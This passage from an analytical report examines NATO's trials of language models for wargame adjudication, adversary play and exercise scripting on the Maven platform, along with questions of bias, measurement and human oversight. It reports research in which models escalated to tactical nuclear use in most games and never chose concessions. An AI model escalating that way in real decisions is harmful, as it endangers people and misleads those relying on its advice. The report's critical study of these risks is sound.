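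### Writing texts and advising players

The German team's positive view of model-written content has stronger support. For *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues had wargaming experts compare texts by people with texts by a language model for various tasks in preparing and running a game. They report that the model matched or surpassed human quality in every task where a comparison was possible. This suggests that a model can save scarce experts time on drafting, but only play can show whether a game built from those texts is balanced or teaches players the right lesson.

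Evidence that language models give players useful advice is weaker. In September 2025 the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence in Slovenia, which is not part of ACT's command structure, ran a wargame with a NATO research group that had developed a chatbot for military decisions. Participants played a historical scenario once without the chatbot and once with it. The next day they did the same with mountain infantry in place of standard infantry. The organisers assessed how quickly and how well players made decisions and whether they met the victory conditions. The centre's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports that AI support "significantly improved" the outcomes and that models tailored to mountain warfare gave better advice than general ones.

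Unlike ACT's published trials, this one compared play with and without AI, but the centre released no figures, and the order of play may explain the result. If the same people played first without the chatbot, as the description suggests, they already knew the scenario when they used the chatbot. Half the groups would have to start with the chatbot to separate its effect from that of practice.

### Playing the adversary

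A model that plays the adversary, or red, side has to behave like a particular adversary, which is harder than making legal moves. The National Security Institute at George Mason University tested this in November 2025 with fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. They faced a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia. The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russian priorities and institutions and penalised escalation.

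In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) found that the model put real pressure on the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked it with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged media footage. The players then disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back. Several participants and outside experts recognised this mix of deniable and legalistic pressure from real Russian behaviour.

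But the experts found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately, and it showed little of the personal risk-taking they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to the models' tendency towards measured, consensus-style answers. The model also rarely explained why it had chosen one action over another, which made it hard to judge whether it was pursuing a plan.

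The aggressor in the German prototype was too aggressive, while Russia in the George Mason model was too cautious. Differences between the two models may explain some of this, but other experiments suggest that the set-up of a game matters a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. In the first two versions, the models set their own aims and avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

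*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a larger experiment of 21 games, in which models used nuclear weapons far more often. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Claude Sonnet 4 in 86% and Gemini 3 Flash in 79%. GPT-5.2 used them in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is not fully separate from the effect of the story.

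| Game | Aims given to the model | Choice of moves | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| German prototype | Capture strategic locations | Fixed set of cards | Favoured military moves |
| George Mason game | Weighted priorities and a penalty for escalation, but no defined end goal | Free | Steady pressure short of open conflict |
| Border dispute, first two versions | None | Free | Avoided war |
| Border dispute, third version | Settle the dispute on its own terms | Free | Nuclear use |
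| Payne's nuclear crises | High-stakes scenarios, 12 of 21 games with a deadline | Menu of described options | Tactical nuclear use in most games |

In this small set of games, the models were most aggressive when they had something to win or a deadline to beat. This pattern is consistent with the German team's caveat but does not prove it, because the games used different models and scenarios, and League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

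Training data may also contribute to escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, so models learn mostly from the public statements. Earlier studies found signs of escalation under other conditions too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested showed some initial escalation, although they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

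The two explanations can both be true, and they call for different remedies. If the game's aims cause the escalation, designers can rewrite those aims. If the training data causes it, ACT would have to choose another model, train the current one further or correct for the bias when interpreting the game's results.

### Games without human players

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error". A wargame exists to study how people reason under pressure, but a game between models produces data about models. The discussion after a wargame, when players explain their choices, is often more valuable than the result. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further, arguing that even a model able to mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

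Some practitioners still see a use for such games. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article on a wargaming website, argues that designers can now run a scenario thousands of times with models before people play it once or twice. Designers could then find a broken rule or an unexpected ending in time to fix it, but a commander could not use the runs to estimate how likely that ending is in a real war.

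The objection applies to only a small part of ACT's work, because its trials mostly keep people in the game. Human players led Sentinel Vanguard, the HQ SACT talk was about supporting human players and adjudicators, and people took part in two of the three phases of Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The AI played the remaining phase alone to test its abilities, which is the purpose Panda and Reddie accept for such games. They also recommend using AI for several jobs ACT has tried, including drafting scenarios and helping adjudicators.

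Keeping people in the game does not remove the problem entirely. If a model plays red, the human blue players are still responding to an opponent whose behaviour may come from a badly worded prompt. If the model plays Russia as patient, as the George Mason model did, a blue team might learn to wait it out and be unprepared for a reckless Russia.

### Reliability, bias and human oversight

The JWC took a sensible first step towards NATO's principle of reliability by assessing adjudication, player assistance, faction management and scenario writing in one project. To show that a model is reliable enough to adjudicate, the JWC would also need to publish how often the model broke a rule. Having the model make each ruling twice, as Epstein did, would measure its consistency with little extra work.

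To meet the principle of bias mitigation, designers would have to look for both excessive aggression and excessive caution. They could play the same scenario with different aims, deadlines and models, then compare the moves with those of a human red team that knows the adversary well. The George Mason game had expert reviewers but no human red team for comparison. Weller and colleagues also asked whether a model trained mostly on Western texts can represent an adversary with a different view of the world. That question remains open, and it also applies to AI-generated opponents in exercises.

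Human oversight is easiest before a game starts. The German developers could take as long as they needed to correct a card. During play, the George Mason gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors, but two got through. The model offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones. The Latvian attaché noticed the second mistake during the game. In a game like Sentinel Vanguard, whose results feed into later modelling of NATO's future forces, an unnoticed error could affect decisions long after the game.

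## Generating storylines and opposing forces for exercises

NATO's large command-post exercises train several headquarters at once, and planners have to write in advance most of the events those headquarters will face. STEADFAST DUEL 2025, which the JWC directed in October of that year, lasted a week, had 16 training audiences and involved over 7,000 people (Kucukaksoy and Lester, 2025, *STEADFAST DUEL 2025*). Preparing it took almost two years. ACT hopes AI can shorten this work and help the people who play the enemy respond faster.

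### Scripting an exercise by hand

The script of an exercise is the Main Events List/Main Incidents List (MEL/MIL). Planners start from a training objective, a skill that a headquarters should practise, and work down to the messages its staff will receive. A storyline is a strand of the plot that serves the objective. Its main developments are called events, and the specific problems that follow from each event are called incidents. An inject is a message, such as an email, phone call or news report, that brings an incident to the staff's attention.

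In the invented example below, a planner asks a language model for material to test whether a headquarters can keep reinforcements moving after it loses a port.

| Level | What the model might draft | What a planner must check |
|---|---|---|
| Storyline | Saboteurs disrupt a Baltic port | Would the adversary do this at this stage of the crisis? |
| Event | An explosion closes the harbour on day 3 | Does another storyline need the harbour open? |
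| Incident | A ship carrying bridging equipment cannot unload | Does the simulation show this ship still at sea on day 3? |
| Inject | At 08:00 the port authority emails that the harbour will stay closed for 48 hours | Could the authority know that yet? Who will play its staff when the headquarters phones back? |

If the exercise controllers postponed the explosion to day 4 because the headquarters was overloaded, the ship would dock and unload on day 3. A brigade's complaint about missing bridges would no longer make sense, and a news report planned for that evening would describe an explosion that had not happened. Planners would have to move or rewrite all of these, then check the new times against every other storyline.

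Building exercises from standard blocks can reduce this work. Colonel Kevin Rafferty of the Joint Warfare Centre explains in the centre's *The Three Swords* (2025) that planners can scale these blocks up or down, move them during the exercise or script new events as it unfolds. He adds that this method still takes a lot of resources.

### The request to industry

ACT considers manual scripting too slow to keep up with demand for new storylines. In Allied Command Transformation's *Automation of the MEL/MIL scripting by using AI* (2025), it asked companies, universities and governments in NATO countries what they could offer, with answers due by 28 November 2025. It listed five scripting functions without describing them in detail. In plain terms, they probably mean the following:

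- **Scenario and inject generation:** drafting the plot and the messages.
- **Alignment with training objectives:** making sure each part of the script exercises a required skill.
- **Dependency and sequencing:** keeping events in a possible order when one of them changes.
- **Inject formatting and dissemination:** putting each message into the right form and sending it to the right people.
- **Validation:** checking the script for errors.

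A language model is well suited to drafting and formatting. Ordinary software is safer for sequencing because it can apply a rule such as "no ship unloads at a closed port" the same way every time. In Frontlines of Rasputitsa, the JWC's wargame experiment, the AI told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors, and a script generator could easily do the same.

ACT wanted the product to connect to two databases. The Joint Exercise Management Module (JEMM) stores the current script and exports it as nested XML, a text format in which one item can contain others. The Training Objective Management Module (TOMM) manages the training objectives and their resources. A tool connected to both could, for example, find an objective that has no inject to test it. ACT also wanted to be able to feed the product other exercise documents as ordinary text.

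Allied Command Transformation cited urgency and required delivery in 2026, but did not commit to buying. It does not appear to have announced a purchase since. By 13 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the deadline for answers, the JWC was demonstrating its own tools to its exercise teams.

### AI in Audacious Training

The JWC's tools belong to the project AI in Audacious Training, part of a wider programme, run jointly with ACO, to make exercises less predictable. Allied Command Transformation's *Audacious Training* (2026) describes exercises with more free play, in which headquarters face unscripted situations, and with opposing forces that try to deceive headquarters and probe their plans. Both make preparation harder because the controllers cannot write every response before the exercise starts.

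After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, ACT set up an Adoption Board to speed up the use of new technology. The board chose AI in Audacious Training as one of its priorities. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2026), Admiral Vandier, ACT's commander, transferred responsibility for implementing it to the JWC in January 2026. HQ SACT kept oversight and was to set up governance, reporting and funding arrangements with the JWC.

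The wider programme accepts imperfect products. In Allied Command Transformation's words, "80% on time delivers more value than 100% too late". That is reasonable for a first draft that a planner has months to correct, but riskier for an enemy move that a headquarters may receive minutes after the software proposes it.

### Exercise tools on the NATO Maven Smart System

The JWC's tools run on the NATO Maven Smart System, which neither the JWC nor ACT owns. NATO's communications and information agency, the NCIA, bought the system for ACO from the American company Palantir in March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). Task Force Maven, a team at ACO's headquarters, SHAPE, leads its introduction. JWC staff first trained on the system in August 2025. Its developers included Palantir engineers and experts from ACT and the NCIA (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025).

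Allied Command Transformation described three exercise tools in May 2026. The JWC oversaw the development of the first two.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Content Creation Operations Hub | ACT has not listed the inputs, but they probably include exercise documents and training objectives | A first storyline and set of injects | Planners edit the draft and can save it for reuse |
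| Opponent Operations Hub | What the Allied forces do during the exercise | Enemy responses that fit the enemy's overall plan | Presumably the team playing the enemy, because the tool only proposes moves |
| Exercise Control Briefing Environment | Briefings, updates and scheduled meetings | One place to hold them, with fewer separate documents and slides | Exercise control staff |

For example, if a headquarters moved its air defences from an airfield to a port, the second tool might propose a missile attack on the airfield. A person playing the enemy could also think of that, but might be busy with several other moves.

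NATO has not said publicly which model writes the storylines or proposes the enemy's moves. The NCIA confirmed in 2025 that the platform includes language models. In August 2026 the Joint Warfare Centre carried a SHAPE report that the platform can run any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta. The storyline tool almost certainly uses a language model because it drafts text. The opponent tool may combine one with other software. The briefing tool, as ACT describes it, would not need generative AI.

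ACT says the platform is not a "black box". That may be true of the parts that organise and display data, but running a language model inside a well-organised platform does not make the model easier to explain.

### Control over invention

Exercise planners sometimes want a model to invent things. Lieutenant Commander Guy Grantham, who works on digital projects at the JWC, writes in The Three Swords that AI produces likely content well but lacks the originality an exercise needs. One remedy he suggests is to adjust the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. The software divides each candidate word's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and over 99% of the time at 0.2.

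Grantham recommends low temperatures for predictable results and higher ones for creative but potentially incorrect answers. This makes sense, but a low temperature only makes the output more consistent. If the model's most probable answer places a ship in the wrong port, the same error will appear in nearly every run.

He also found that automation forced the centre to define its work more clearly. In the traditional process, planners could simply make a decision at a conference. To build an AI version they could trust, they had to specify how they reached the decision and what data they needed.

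### The trials of spring 2026

The Joint Force Training Centre (JFTC), ACT's tactical training centre in Poland, tried an AI agent during LOYAL LEDA 2026. The exercise ran from 3 to 12 March, involved over 4,000 troops and four corps headquarters, and took 18 months to plan, according to the JFTC's *Deter and Defend. NATO Exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026* (2026). A small team gave the agent the exercise's reference documents and used it to help generate events for "dynamic play", the unscripted phase.

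Allied Command Transformation reports that this trial tested how the agent worked, identified constraints and helped assess its place in the JFTC's planning. The JFTC plans to use Maven to generate content for LOYAL LEDA 2027, so the results cannot have discouraged it much. But other exercise centres can learn little from the trial, because the command does not say what the constraints were, how many events the agent drafted or how many the controllers used.

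In May 2026 the JWC used AI on a larger exercise, STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, with about 8,000 participants. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the JWC's commander, said the centre had tested Maven functions that automated scripting and the opposing force's responses. Nearly 550 staff used Maven to deliver the exercise, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2026), but that figure does not show how many used the scripting tools or whether the tools saved time.

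STEADFAST DUEL 2025 also included an ACT experiment with language models, but it concerned a digital command-and-control system that might help headquarters make decisions. Kucukaksoy and Lester give no results for the experiment and do not connect it with writing the script.

### Measuring the benefit

In May 2026 the JWC and the JFTC were preparing a plan to compare existing methods with AI-enabled ones. Allied Command Transformation named five possible measures, most of which need careful interpretation:

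- **Time to build a script.** This should include the time that planners spend correcting the draft.
- **Number of scenario versions.** More versions may mean that planners explored more ideas, or that the early drafts were poor.
- **Response delay during the exercise.** A fast response only helps if a real opponent might plausibly have made it.
- **Exercise control staff's workload.** Hours worked would capture part of this, but a shorter shift spent checking text under pressure could be harder.
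- **Reuse of content.** Reuse saves work but can make exercises more predictable, which the wider programme is trying to avoid.

The centres also plan to ask planners and experts about the quality of the events and the credibility of the enemy's actions. This is essential, because none of the five measures would show whether the script was good. Ideally, the experts should rate human and AI drafts without knowing which is which. The centres need to collect figures on the old method while some planners still use it.

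The plan has produced no public figures so far. ACT had intended to show a proof of concept at the NATO summit in July 2026 and then test a basic working version in STEADFAST DUEL 2026 that October. ACT's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026), published shortly before the summit, does not include AI in Audacious Training among the three areas it lists for ACT's presentation there. There is no public account of the demonstration, so ACT may have cancelled it or held it without publicity. By early December, neither ACT nor the JWC appeared to have published any results from the October test.

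ACT claims more in its promotional material than this evidence supports. Its undated fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence in Audacious Training* says that AI "is dramatically reducing the personnel required" for exercises, but gives no numbers.

### The "army of AI agents"

Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* reported a different experiment on 30 November 2026, one belonging to ACO rather than ACT or the JWC. The director of Task Force Maven came from SHAPE to lead it at Oxford Brookes University in England, as Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* confirms.

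The scenario, Winter Storm 2030, involved Russian aggression in the High North. AI agents recommended actions to commanders, such as where to send a surveillance aircraft. One officer said the AI wrote a six-page warning order in 45 seconds, saving him two days on formatting and language alone. His account suggests that AI can draft military documents quickly, but it is one person's estimate and does not cover accuracy. The agents helped commanders plan operations, whereas the JWC's tools help controllers create the situations commanders face.

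### NATO Secret and fewer staff

*NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026) reports that Von Butler told a conference in London that the JWC's use of AI in exercises was still at a "baby stage". The centre has to represent the member countries' defence plans, three million troops and 18 command structures, as well as Russia's capabilities. It used fictitious scenarios until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but now bases its exercises on real plans.

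The scripts can therefore reveal secrets, and von Butler said he would consider only products that could operate at NATO Secret level. This rules out many commercial services. Maven has approval to run on NATO's classified network, which gives it an advantage over products that would still need approval. NCIA's *Data Science and AI Sandbox* describes a classified NATO environment for building and testing AI, and ACT says it is helping to prepare digital and AI tools for practical use.

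He also has orders to reduce the number of people who prepare exercises, and will not buy a tool that needs another 100 or 200 people to run it. He expects AI to reduce the number needed for the assessment afterwards too. Assessing an exercise like STEADFAST DETERRENCE takes 200 to 250 people, and he thinks 20 or 30 could do it with AI, a cut of 85 to 92%. This is a forecast, and he acknowledged that assessment still requires human judgement.

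### Responsibility for the script

Keeping planners in charge of the final text fits NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability, but it only works if they have time to read what they approve. As an invented example, if a planner needs 30 minutes to write an inject and 10 minutes to check one from a model, writing 200 injects takes 100 hours and checking 200 drafts takes about 33. If the centre uses the extra speed to produce 600 injects, checking them takes 100 hours, so planners save no time. If it has also cut staff, each remaining planner has more to check.

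Grantham wants all JWC staff to act as "human filters" who judge whether AI output is accurate, ethical and relevant. This is harder during an exercise than before it, because slow checks would delay an opponent that is meant to react quickly. The JWC could let controllers approve routine messages quickly and require a second person to check any move that would change the course of the exercise. It could also record each reviewer's changes to see whether people were correcting the drafts or simply accepting them.

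Governability also requires that staff can switch the tool off and carry on. To do that during an exercise, they would need a stock of approved injects and enough people who can write new ones and play the enemy without it. The JWC would lose that safeguard if it reduced its staff to the number needed when the software works.
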